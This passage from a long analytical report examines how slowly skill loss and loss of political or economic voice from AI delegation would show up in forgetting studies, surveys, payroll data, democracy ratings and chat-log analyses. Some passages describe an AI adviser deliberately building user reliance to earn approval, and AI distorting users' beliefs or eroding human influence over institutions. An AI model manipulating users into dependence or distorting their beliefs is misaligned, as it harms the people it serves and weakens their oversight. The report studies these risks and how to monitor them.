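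The most reassuring result comes from the setting most like an office. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* (Boone, Ganeshan and Hicks, 2008) used seven years of project data from an architectural engineering firm and found "virtually no depreciation of knowledge". The study covers only one firm, and if its workload was steady, slow forgetting would have been hard to detect.

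### Whether these rates apply to offices that use AI

These organisations forgot while they were still doing the work themselves. In an office that delegates work to AI, q has to count only the work people still do. If managers entered the combined output of the engineers and the AI agent, they would conclude that the team's experience was growing.

Suppose the debugging team has fixed 100 faults a month by hand for years, and the agent then starts fixing 80 of them. The team's experience falls towards a fifth of its old level. The erosion lag is the time until fixing a fault by hand takes the engineers 50% longer, the threshold for a material loss suggested earlier. The last column of the table gives this lag for each estimate of forgetting, using Benkard's value of b throughout.

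| Setting | Experience lost per month | Left after a year without practice | Erosion lag for the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships (Argote, Beckman and Epple) | 15–25% | 3–14% | 3–6 months |
| Ambulances (David and Brachet) | 11% | 24% | 8 months |
| Liberty ships (Thompson, as Hidalgo reports it) | 3–6% | 48–69% | 15–30 months |
| Aircraft (Benkard) | 4% | 61% | 22 months |
| Architectural engineering (Boone and colleagues) | Almost none | Almost all | Many years, if ever |

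The lower rows are the better guide for most offices. Thompson's figures come from better records than the earlier figures for the same yards. Benkard notes that shipyards, aircraft factories and franchise stores all have fairly high turnover, and doubts that forgetting matters in every industry. An office with stable staff and good files should lose knowledge more slowly. Hong (2025) similarly argues in *When does employee turnover matter?*, a study of IT projects at 94 US federal agencies, that central authority and standardised tasks can preserve knowledge that would otherwise leave with the staff.

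A loss of 0% to 6% a month is therefore a reasonable starting range, which means an erosion lag of at least 15 months for the team. The upper end of the lag is far less certain, because the architectural firm never stopped designing buildings. Its data therefore cannot support the literal meaning of a λ of 1, which is that a firm could stop for thirty years and resume where it left off.

The calculation so far also assumes that the engineers learn nothing from the faults the agent fixes. Benkard's treatment of the two TriStar versions suggests a way to relax this:

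K(t) = λK(t−1) + faults fixed by hand + θ × faults fixed by the agent,

where θ is how much a fault fixed by the agent teaches the team, compared with one fixed by hand. With a λ of 0.96 and a θ of 0.1, the team crosses the threshold after 26 months instead of 22. If θ is 0.7, as it was between the two aircraft, the team never crosses it, and fixing a fault by hand never takes more than 19% longer than before.

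What people learn from the AI's work can therefore matter as much as how fast they forget. The studies of individuals suggest that θ varies widely. The customer-service agents evidently learned from suggested replies, whereas programmers who had a chatbot write their code learned much less than those who wrote it themselves.

Evidence on whole organisations is scarcer. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, an article in Communications of the ACM, the management researcher Janet Rafner warns that deskilling can erode "the capacity of organizations", but the studies the article describes tested or surveyed individuals. Rafner and a colleague, Jacob Sherson, want organisations to track human capacity as well as technical performance. The debugging team could do this by timing itself on a few faults without the agent each quarter, and could eventually use those times to estimate its own λ.

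### When nobody can say why

AI could also change λ itself. It could lower λ, for example, by leaving the reasons for decisions unrecorded. Suppose an engineer limits a program to three attempts at logging in to a bank's server because the bank locks the account after four. The engineer may leave a note in the code or at least remember the reason. If an AI agent chooses the limit, the change is on record, but the reason may be in a deleted conversation or nowhere. Two years later, someone could raise the limit to five without knowing that the bank would lock the account.

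The number of people who can explain each part of the software may fall, and the risk that nobody can explain it rises faster than that number falls. Suppose four of the twelve engineers understand the payment system, one randomly chosen engineer is replaced each year, and no newcomer learns how the system works. The chance that nobody understands it after five years is about 0.5%. If only one engineer understands it initially, the chance is 35%. The software still runs as before when the last engineer who understands it leaves, so the loss may go unnoticed at first.

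### AI as a store of institutional memory

AI can also preserve knowledge that an organisation would otherwise lose. It can search ten years of fault reports for one that resembles today's, or turn a departing engineer's messages into a guide. If the company keeps the agent's logs, it may have a fuller account of what the agent tried than most engineers write about their own work. David and Brachet note that failing to record experience makes both kinds of forgetting worse, because existing workers have no records to refresh their memories and new ones cannot draw on what their predecessors knew. Better records should therefore reduce both.

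Their figures give a rough idea of the possible gain. If records had preserved the experience of departed paramedics as well as the remaining paramedics retained theirs, the ambulance companies would have kept about 35% of their experience after a year instead of 24%. Offices might gain more, since office workers can write down more of what they know than paramedics can.

If nobody recorded why the login limit was three, even an AI system that searches records well can only guess the reason from the code. People may also be unable to use a record if they have no experience of the work. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* retells Hidalgo's story of Moses Brown, a New England textile maker who had acquired a copy of an English spinning machine. Nobody there could run it properly until Samuel Slater, who had worked with such machines in Britain, arrived and repaired it.

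To add to capacity, an AI archive must also be usable when the system is off. A guide written by the agent meets this condition if engineers can open and follow it on their own. If they can reach the knowledge only by asking the agent, an outage or a cancelled contract would take it away just when they have to work by hand. The team could test this by giving a newcomer an old fault and the written records, without the agent, and seeing how far the newcomer gets.

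## When statistics on skills and jobs would show a decline

The debugging team can find out what it has lost by testing itself without the agent. Governments and professions rely on surveys, registers and payroll data, most of which were set up before people began delegating work to AI. The reporting lag depends on how often the data are collected, how long they take to publish and how many observations are needed to distinguish a decline from chance. The data may never show the loss if their categories mix people who have the skill with people who lack it, or if people can use AI during a skills test.

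### How often anyone tests

If a survey runs every T years and its results take p years to publish, a loss takes between p and T + p years to appear in them, or T/2 + p on average. The last column of the table applies this to a material fall in January 2026. The fall is in skills for the first two rows and in jobs for the next two.

| Instrument | Last data collected | Published | Next round | A fall in January 2026 would appear |
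|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) | September 2022 to August 2023 | 10 December 2024 | 2028 in eight other countries, about 2032–33 in the rest | About the end of 2034 |
| PISA (15-year-olds) | 2025 | 8 September 2026 | 2029 | About September 2030 |
| US monthly payroll survey | Every month | Early the next month | Monthly | February 2026 |
| Annual correction of the payroll survey | March 2026 | Preliminary 28 August 2026, final due February 2027 | March 2027 | February 2027 |
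| US occupational classification | 2018 version in force | – | Final version 2027, in use from 2028 | Never (it only defines the categories) |

PIAAC comes closest to a national measure of what adults can do unaided. It tests literacy, numeracy and problem solving, and the OECD (2024), a policy organisation of mostly rich countries, gave it to around 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. According to the OECD's *The methodology of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills*, people take the test on the interviewer's tablet while the interviewer watches, so they can hardly consult a chatbot. Going by the dates in the OECD's *PIAAC 2nd Cycle Database*, ChatGPT appeared in the third month of fieldwork, so the results can serve as a baseline for adults who had barely begun to delegate anything to AI.

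PIAAC runs every ten years, according to NCES's *PIAAC Cycle 2 Methodology and Technical Notes*. The next comparison will come in 2034 if the next round keeps to that interval and takes as long to publish as the last one. INAPP's *PIAAC Survey* (2024), from an Italian institute that helped to run the last round, describes that round's timeline. Work began in 2018, the pandemic delayed the pilot from 2020 to 2021, and checking the data took until August 2024. Eight countries that missed the last round, including Slovenia, Greece and Australia, will run the main survey in 2028. The Slovenian Institute for Adult Education's *Meeting of national coordinators and lead partners of the second cycle* gives December 2029 as the expected date for their first data.

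Even then, PIAAC could not show whether skills in a particular profession had declined. The last round tested about 5,000 people per country on average. If 1% of them were software developers, that would be 50 people, and only about 33 would have taken each test, because each person takes two of the three. None of the tests involves finding a fault in a program.

PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, is more frequent, but K-12 Dive reports that it moved from a three-year to a four-year cycle after 2025. The change adds a year to the longest possible wait for the next test.

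The 2025 round of PISA, the first since chatbots came into wide use, showed a decline. In the speech *International launch of PISA 2025*, the OECD's secretary-general, Cormann (2026), reported that average reading scores in OECD countries had fallen by 14 points since 2022, the largest drop between two rounds. Mathematics scores fell by 9 points, and science scores held steady.

It is unclear how much of this decline is due to AI. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports a 28-point fall in reading scores since 2015, so about half of the fall came before 2022. The pace then more than doubled, from about 2 points a year to almost 5. This acceleration is consistent with an effect of AI, but Cormann pointed to other changes, such as more time on social media and less reading for pleasure. Students who used AI to summarise, draft or do research scored about 20 points lower in science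 than students who did not, while those who used it weekly for general purposes did about as well as non-users. The 20-point gap may arise because weaker students are more likely to hand over their schoolwork to AI. An education minister therefore cannot tell from these results what caused the decline, and a dispute about the cause can lengthen the decision lag.

### What the jobs figures can miss

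Employment figures appear much sooner. The US payroll survey covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, according to the American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare* (2026), and its results usually come out on the first Friday of the following month. Once a year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics corrects them against tax records that nearly all employers must file, which take longer to compile. In late August, Berger's *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate* (2026) noted that the monthly figures ran to July 2026 but the fuller count from tax records only to December 2025.

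The corrections are usually small, averaging 0.2% of all jobs over the ten years before 2025. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its March 2025 total by 862,000 jobs, or 0.5%, according to its *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026). Its preliminary estimate of the cut, five months before that announcement, was 911,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *Payroll job count to be revised down by 911,000, BLS says* (2025).

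Errors in single industries can be much larger than the error in the total. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) gives a preliminary correction for March 2026 of only −0.1% overall but +3% for the information sector, which includes software publishing. The monthly survey had missed about 87,000 jobs there. For up to a year, anyone watching that sector for losses caused by AI would have seen employment figures that were too low. An error of 3% is small compared with the gap in young people's employment described earlier, but it could easily hide the start of a slow decline in a profession or be mistaken for one.

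Occupational categories can hide more of a decline in skills than errors in the data do. US agencies sort all paid work into 867 detailed occupations, under rules set out in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*. Trainees are counted in the occupation they are training for, so a profession that stops taking juniors looks the same as one that loses a few people of every age, unless another source gives their ages. A software developer who traces faults by hand and one who approves an AI agent's repairs can also be classified under the same occupation.

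New kinds of work may not get a code in the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) for years. An occupation has to be large enough for surveys to pick up, and until then its workers are counted in an existing category or one labelled "All Other". The current review began in June 2024, and the first round of public proposals closed that August, before coding agents spread widely in 2025. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision*, a second call for comments has no date yet, and agencies will start using the new version in 2028. A new category would have no earlier data, so it would take at least another year of data to show whether its numbers were rising or falling.

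### How many cases it takes to see a loss

Even records that hospitals update daily can take years to show a loss. Suppose a doctor finds a polyp in 35% of colonoscopies and, after a few years of using AI, would find one in only 30% without it. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power) and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of examinations they need in each period is then

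n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm and 0.84 sets the power. For this doctor,

n = 7.84 × (0.2275 + 0.21) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,370.

Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% requires the same number of examinations. At 300 examinations a year, the doctor needs more than four and a half years of data from before the change and as much from after it. A smaller loss takes far longer to detect, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of examinations needed. Detecting a fall from 35% to 32.5% would require about 5,600 examinations in each period, or almost 19 years' worth.

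Pooling results from several doctors shortens the wait. Ten doctors working at the same rate reach 1,370 examinations in five and a half months, and a hundred reach that number in less than three weeks. But the pooled figure doesn't show which doctors have declined, and it could stay level while three got much worse and the others improved.

Pooling also works less well if AI affects doctors differently and the aim is to learn about doctors in general. Suppose the true changes average −5 percentage points but vary between doctors with a standard deviation of 5. Ten doctors would need about 6,350 examinations between them in each period, which would take just over two years. Twenty doctors would need about 2,260, which would take four and a half months. Adding doctors therefore helps more than collecting more examinations from the same few.

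The Norwegian colonoscopy trial shows how these delays add up. Pedersen and colleagues planned to detect a rise from 30% to 35% and calculated that they needed 688 examinations in each phase for each group of doctors, half of what the standard formula gives. They later enlarged the trial and put its power at 87%. By the standard formula, the examinations done before and after AI gave about a 70% chance of detecting a 5-point change among the experienced doctors and a little over 40% among the less experienced ones. The trial, which involved 13 doctors at three clinics, began in November 2021, finished in June 2025 and appeared in print in June 2026. The results took more than four and a half years and did not rule out a moderate loss.

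### When people refuse to work without AI

Researchers can measure what AI adds, or what people can do without it, only if some people are still willing to stop using it. In a follow-up to its study of software developers, METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, found that fewer developers were willing to work without AI.

In METR's first study, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In August 2025, METR began a second study with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. The developers described more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less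 to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Some left tasks unfinished when they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble recording their hours.

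The missing people and tasks are likely to be the ones that AI speeds up most, so the estimates probably understate its effect, though by how much is a guess. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the published data, estimates that AI saved 6% of the time overall, and 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour. TFD then made assumptions that deliberately lean towards a large effect, namely that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing half resembled the most favourable cases in the data, and arrived at about 20%.

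The experiment also can't separate skill loss from improvements in AI, because it measures the ratio of time with AI to time without it, which falls if AI improves or if developers get worse at working alone. Among the returning developers, the ratio fell from 1.19 to 0.82. If skill loss explained the whole drop, their work without AI would have to take 45% longer than it did less than a year earlier. Better tools and more practice with them are much more likely to explain most of the drop, but a smaller loss of skill could have contributed.

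METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks that it would set itself. If comparable developers did equally difficult fixed tasks without AI every year, their times would also show directly whether unaided performance was falling.

People who agree to work without AI may also use it in secret, as many did in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies. If 30% of a comparison group does so, a study will measure a true difference of 5 percentage points as 3.5 and need about twice as many cases to detect it. The OECD found that 46% of students in its member countries use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. As that share grows, studies in schools will also have a weaker comparison group, because the students who never use chatbots will become fewer and probably less typical.

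### Early warnings and who collects them

Errors, accidents and shortages are late indicators of skill loss. A shortage of experts can take decades to develop, and errors stay hidden while the AI works well. Accidents are usually so rare that an alarming number must happen before a rise is statistically convincing. If one case in 10,000 ends in an accident and a loss of skill raises that rate by half, detecting the rise would take about 784,000 cases in each period, by the formula used for the colonoscopies. The later period would then have had about 118 accidents instead of 78.

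Some indicators change before capacity has fallen far. They include the hours people practise without AI, the number of juniors employers hire, and scores on tests with the AI switched off.

Nobody yet measures how many hours a whole workforce spends practising its skills without AI. FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics plans to add questions on AI to the American Time Use Survey, in which people account for 24 hours of their day. The questions still needed official clearance when the Bureau announced them. They should run for two years from January 2027, so the full results cannot arrive before 2029. They would be the first in a federal survey to link people's use of AI, including which tasks they used it for, to a detailed record of what they did. Researchers could then estimate roughly how much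 work people still do without AI, but they probably couldn't tell whether an engineer had traced a memory fault unaided that year.

Other surveys could ask about delegation more directly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) proposes asking workers whether they have used AI for tasks they previously did without it, and how many extra hours they would need to do the same work if they lost access. The second question comes close to measuring unaided performance, but workers would have to guess the answer, and METR found that developers' estimates of how much time AI saves them can be quite wrong. The think tank also wants questions on AI in a new survey that will follow young Americans for decades, starting in 2027. Those questions would help detect never-skilling, provided the survey includes them from the first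 interview.

Figures on entry-level hiring are already available, mostly from private sources. The payroll company ADP has the records used for the US estimates of young workers' employment, and the National Student Clearinghouse counts students each autumn. Government data are weaker. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the monthly survey of about 60,000 US households is too small to follow subgroups of workers in many occupations. If the survey found 40 software developers under 26 in one month, a true fall of 20% would lower the count by eight, but chance alone typically shifts a count of that size by about six. A separate survey of hiring gets answers from 7,000 to 8,000 businesses a month and does not record occupations.

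The think tank's preferred remedy is to add occupation and hours to the wage records that employers already send to state governments every quarter. Most states require neither. The change would make it possible to track a single occupation using data on far more people than any survey reaches, but it would need new laws, funding or voluntary action by the states.

Tests of people working without AI are the most informative early indicator, but also the scarcest. PIAAC and PISA test general skills, with years between rounds. Norway's colonoscopy registry, Gastronet, is one of the few sources that could track a specific professional skill today. It records whether doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, and Pedersen and colleagues explain that this measure needs no laboratory result. If hospitals also record whether the AI software was on, the registry could continuously track how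 a large pool of doctors performs without it.

A purpose-built test can detect a decline much sooner than ordinary work would. The debugging team set its threshold at a 50% increase in the time taken to trace planted faults. If the standard deviation of these times is about equal to their average, that increase is half a standard deviation, and the formula for averages (15.7 ÷ 0.5²) gives 63 timed faults in each period. Twelve engineers who each trace one fault a month without the agent would complete 63 in a little over five months. A single doctor would need more than ten times as long to detect the fall in the colonoscopy example.

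Early indicators produce more false alarms than late ones. Hours of unaided practice can fall without any loss of skill if occasional practice is enough, and hiring can fall because of interest rates or remote work. An employer can limit the effort wasted on false alarms by first testing people without AI when practice or hiring drops, and changing their training only if the scores have fallen too.

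Statistics can show a decline only if they include a measurement from before it. In 2025, 64% of students were proficient in PISA's new test of computational problem solving, according to Cormann, but with no earlier round for comparison, nobody can tell whether that share is rising or falling. The 2029 round may not help either, because the OECD plans to use that slot for a test of media and AI literacy.

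## When a loss of economic or political voice would show

Skills surveys and payroll data show what people can do and whether they have work, but not whether anyone responds to what they want. *Voice* is people's ability to influence firms, governments and public debate. It depends partly on capacity, since people who cannot form or state a view without AI have little to argue for. It also depends on whether the people in charge have any reason to respond.

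Suppose residents object to 20 of a town council's proposals each year, and the council changes eight of them. Five years later, an AI system drafts the proposals, summarises the objections and recommends a response, which councillors nearly always accept. Residents vote and object as often as before, but the council now changes only two proposals a year. The residents may have lost most of their political voice, even though they still have the same rights.

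Residents may also have lost no voice, if the AI drafts better proposals and the remaining objections are weak. Their voice depends on whether the council would have decided differently if they had wanted something else. No public record shows this, so every existing measure of voice is indirect.

### Why the visible signs can stay the same

Income is a poor guide to economic or political voice. Kulveit and colleagues describe "relative disempowerment", in which people stay wealthy but their share of economic influence shrinks. Workers' share of output could fall towards zero while people live well on dividends or government payments. Growth would be high and could hide the change.

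People can also keep their formal rights after losing the influence those rights once gave them. A government funded by taxes on workers needs them to be productive and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if it instead raises most of its money from AI companies and pays citizens an income, it has less reason to listen to citizens and gains economic leverage over them. Elections could still continue on schedule with the usual turnout. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of civilisational risks, adds that each transfer of a decision to an AI system may be reasonable, but together these transfers weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions.

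People can also lose influence over their own choices while remaining free to ignore advice. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models someone who follows an AI adviser in a share of their decisions. In simplified form,

share next month = (1 − decay) × share this month + pull × (1 − share this month),

where pull is how strongly the advice builds reliance and decay is how quickly reliance fades. With an illustrative pull of 0.10 and a decay of 0.02, a person who starts by following none of the advice follows it in 65% of decisions after a year and eventually in 83%. Oberman gives the example of a driver who stops checking directions because they are usually right, and a year later cannot reconstruct the route alone. The driver still wants to go to the same places and doesn't experience the change as a loss.

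An adviser rewarded for users' approval may have reason to build this reliance if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, building reliance is the adviser's best strategy when the relationship lasts sixteen exchanges, but not when it lasts fifteen. The model is deliberately simplified and leaves out people who use advice to make better plans of their own.

### Five measures and their delays

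Several regular measures might show a loss of voice. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives the labour share, the percentage of US business output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, rates democracy in 179 countries. The OECD (2026) asks people in 38 countries how much they trust public institutions. The American National Election Studies record whether voters believe officials care what people like them think, and the World Values Survey measures how much control people in dozens of countries feel they have over their lives.

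| Measure | How often | Latest results | A fall in January 2026 would appear | A loss it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US labour share | Quarterly | July–September 2026, published in November | About May 2026 | Workers keep their pay but decide less |
| V-Dem ratings | Yearly | End of 2025, published in March 2026 | About March 2027 | Institutions keep their powers but respond less |
| OECD trust survey | Every two years | Mostly autumn 2025, published in June 2026 | About mid-2028 | People do not notice the loss |
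| American National Election Studies | Main survey every four years | 2024 election | About 2029 | Voice falls and recovers between elections |
| World Values Survey | About every five years | 2017–2022 round; next planned for 2024–2026 | About 2030 or later | People feel in control because the AI's choices suit them |

The dates assume that each survey keeps to its usual timetable and that the fall is large enough to stand out.

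#### The labour share

The labour share is relevant to voice because workers who can strike or resign have influence over firms that need them. It is also the fastest of these measures to be published. The Bureau of Labor Statistics released a first figure for the second quarter of 2026 only 37 days after the quarter ended. That figure, 52.9%, was the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* later revised it to 52.8%.

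Other revisions have been larger. Fortune (2026) reported a record low of 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025. Indeed Hiring Lab later described the first figure for early 2026, 54.1%, as the record low, so the Bureau must have revised the third-quarter figure upwards in the meantime. The Bureau then revised the 54.1% to 53.7%, according to Popular Information, which puts the share at 63.9% in early 2000. The share has therefore fallen by an average of about 0.4 percentage points a year since 2000, and a single revision can be as large as a typical year's decline. A government shutdown also delayed the figures for the third quarter of 2025 by two months, according to the Productivity Institute.

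The labor share began falling long before modern AI, which makes any effect of AI hard to pick out. GDN Online attributes the decline to weaker unions and the move of manufacturing abroad, with automation and potentially AI contributing more recently. In the third quarter of 2026, the share was 1.6% lower than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). It fell by almost 0.9 percentage points, about twice the average pace since 2000. One year of faster decline is weak evidence of a new cause, especially when corporate profits are high.

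The level also depends on the definition. The Commerce Department's measure, pay and benefits as a share of all US income, stood at 49.6% in the same quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The Bureau's measure also includes an estimate of self-employed people's labour income, which assumes that they earn the same per hour as employees. If AI lets a self-employed consultant earn twice as much an hour, this measure does not count the extra as labour income.

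Even a perfectly measured labour share would be only loosely related to economic or political voice. A manager who approves whatever the AI recommends may earn the same salary as one who makes the decisions. Workers who own and vote company stock could also gain influence even as their pay shrinks relative to output.

#### A fast decline and a slow one in V-Dem's ratings

V-Dem asks researchers and other specialists to rate countries on measures such as media censorship and the impartiality of officials. Typically five or more people rate each indicator, and the project combines dozens of indicators into indices that run from 0 to 1. Its Liberal Democracy Index for the United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, by far the largest one-year drop in a record that goes back to 1789. The largest changes were in limits on presidential power, the rule of law, and freedom of expression.

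The second Trump administration took office on 20 January 2025, and the V-Dem Institute released its annual report on 17 March 2026, according to Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026). Changes early in 2025 therefore took up to 14 months to be reported, and changes at the end of December took 11 weeks. Election scores lag further because experts rate elections only in years when they are held. The US election scores for 2025 rely on the 2024 elections, so a deterioration in early 2025 could not appear in them until after the 2026 midterms, probably in March 2027.

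This decline was unusually abrupt, as only 36 of the index's 25,464 yearly observations show a larger drop. A slow decline takes much longer to establish. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) finds that the average country's score peaked at 0.41 in 2012 and has since fallen by 10%, but the fall has been statistically significant only since 2020. Each year's scores come out the following spring, so firm evidence of the fall was not available until about 2021, nine years after the peak.

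A slow decline in one country could be harder still to detect. V-Dem puts the US score for 2025 between 0.51 and 0.62, a range with about a two-in-three chance of containing the true value. If the score fell by 0.01 a year, it would take six years to move from the best estimate to the bottom of that range. V-Dem also recalculates its whole dataset every year, as Nord and colleagues explain, so a small decline in one edition may look different in the next.

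Some losses of voice might not lower experts' scores. For example, experts can rate whether a legislature investigates the government, but if legislators and ministers rely on the same AI system to work out what went wrong, investigations may continue as usual while finding less.

#### Asking people whether they feel heard

Surveys can detect a loss of voice that leaves institutions formally intact, provided people notice it. In the OECD's latest trust survey, an average of 40% of people reported high or moderately high trust in their national government, up from 39% two years earlier, and 43% reported low or no trust. But a stable average can hide a fall in one country. Trust in Greece's government fell from 32% to 24%, according to ot.gr (2026).

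Trust is related to voice but distinct from it. The OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) finds that trust varies most with people's sense of political agency and with partisanship. People may therefore trust a government more because their party won, with no change in how it responds to the public. They may also trust it more because AI has shortened the wait for a passport, even as they lose influence over its policies.

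The American National Election Studies come closer to measuring voice. Since 1952 they have asked whether respondents believe public officials care what people like them think, but the main survey takes place only around presidential elections. The World Values Survey's question about freedom of choice and control is also close. But it concerns people's lives in general, and someone in the position of Oberman's driver could honestly report a great deal of control.

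### What Kulveit and colleagues would measure

None of these measures was designed for AI, so Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators of human influence over the economy, culture and politics. Only the labour share has a long official record.

| Area | Proposed indicator | Collected today |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP | Yes |
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | No; national accounts mix it with other income from capital |
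| Economy | Major company decisions made mainly by AI, and spending by AI without supervision | No regular public series |
| Economy | Distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Partly, through industry accounts |
| Culture | Share of widely consumed content made mainly by people or by AI | Occasional estimates |
| Culture | Number and depth of relationships between people and AI | Separate surveys and company studies |
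| Culture | How well AI can persuade people or affect their emotions | Tests by researchers and developers |
| Politics | Complexity of legislation | Rarely, though researchers can calculate it from public texts |
| Politics | AI's role in courts, policy-making and security | No regular public series |
| Politics | How far democratic mechanisms influence outcomes | Partly, through expert ratings and surveys |

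Some of the missing indicators would be easy to collect. A company could count how often managers reject an AI system's recommendations. If that rate fell from 20% to 2%, the system might have improved or the managers might have stopped checking. The company could find out which by slipping in a few bad recommendations and seeing whether managers reject them, much as the debugging team could plant faults.

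Other measures would be hard to interpret. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using the complexity of legislation to gauge whether people can understand the law. But AI can explain a complicated law to someone who could never have read it, and a short, clear law can still ignore what voters want. They also want to track how changes in one area affect others, for example through the use of AI in lobbying, which would require records from both companies and governments.

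### Disempowering patterns in conversations with Claude

Users' conversations already give AI companies a large source of data on how people hand over judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, but this study is about individuals. It counts a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

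In one example about political voice, someone who wants to protect a forest from development is short of time and asks an AI to draft a public comment. If the comment misstates their position, they are disempowered in this sense, even though they could have written an accurate one themselves.

Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for harm. They looked for conversations in which the AI might distort someone's beliefs, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory, or in which people handed it moral judgements or decisions that depend on their values. A smaller Claude model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and a larger one then rated the potential for harm in the rest from none to severe.

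Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In about one conversation in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, which was classed as a risk factor rather than as disempowerment itself. In 0.048% of conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In another 0.018%, the user appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the AI had written and then regretting it. These last two figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

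Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on society and culture, and less than 1% of those on software development. The study is therefore better evidence about private life than about politics, although a habit of asking an AI who is right could carry over from one to the other.

The ratings are also rough. The larger model came within one level of human raters on a four-level severity scale more than 95% of the time. That measure counts "mild" and "moderate" as a match, even though the main trend figures include only conversations rated moderate or severe.

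#### Why the rising trend is uncertain

Sharma and colleagues also looked further back, using more than 560,000 interactions that people had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, especially after May 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs peaked at about 1% in August 2025, then partly declined. Estimates for the final month are less precise because it has about 6,500 interactions, compared with almost 43,000 in each of the other months.

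Most people never rate a conversation, and those who do may differ from the rest. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, and 30 of them have disempowerment potential. A better model then makes fewer coding mistakes, so users submit 400 fewer negative ratings. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rises from 3% to 5%, although the number is still 30. Something like this may have happened, since the proportion of thumbs-up ratings rose from 76% to 84% in a year while software development's share of the rated conversations fell.

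A change in the subjects people discussed cannot explain the whole trend, because disempowerment potential also rose within the subjects where it was most common. But more vulnerable people may have started rating conversations, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The rise was steepest around the release of two new Claude models, but it was gradual, and Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to any single cause.

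### A fast signal that companies control

Usage logs could reveal a change far sooner than any survey. If the share of conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs rose from 0.076% to 0.1%, detecting the rise would take about 240,000 conversations in each period, by the formula used for the colonoscopies. Sharma and colleagues' sample contained about that many conversations for every 1.3 days it covered, so almost all of the delay would come from analysis and publication.

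However, the signal would capture only part of the loss. The study examined conversations one at a time, so it could not follow a person who relied on Claude a little more each month. It also excluded uses in which no one discusses a decision, such as an AI agent choosing a supplier for a firm. A citizen who never uses AI could lose voice because the government no longer depends on their taxes, and chat logs would not show it.

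AI companies also decide what to measure and whether to publish it. Full disclosure may conflict with their interests. Users gave conversations with disempowerment potential more thumbs-up ratings than average, so a company that reduced such conversations might make its product less popular. Anthropic allowed this study to appear, but a rival with worse results could keep them private. Results from Claude may not apply to other chatbots, which behave differently and attract different users.

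Sharma and colleagues published their instructions for classifying conversations, so other companies could repeat the analysis. A regulator could require large providers to apply the same instructions to a random sample of conversations every month and report only the totals. Outside auditors could check how each company drew its sample. Whenever a company replaced the model that classifies the conversations, it would need to run the old and new models on the same conversations to avoid mistaking a difference between the models for a change in users.

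Providers would also have to start collecting data before they needed the results. Sharma and colleagues had to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to study earlier periods because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time.

### When delegation gives people more choice

People can gain political voice even as fewer of them participate directly. Suppose 40 residents used to speak at planning meetings, most of them retired or with flexible jobs. Now only ten speak, but another 400 ask an AI system to explain the plans and write objections that accurately state their views. If the council responds to those objections, residents have more influence than before.

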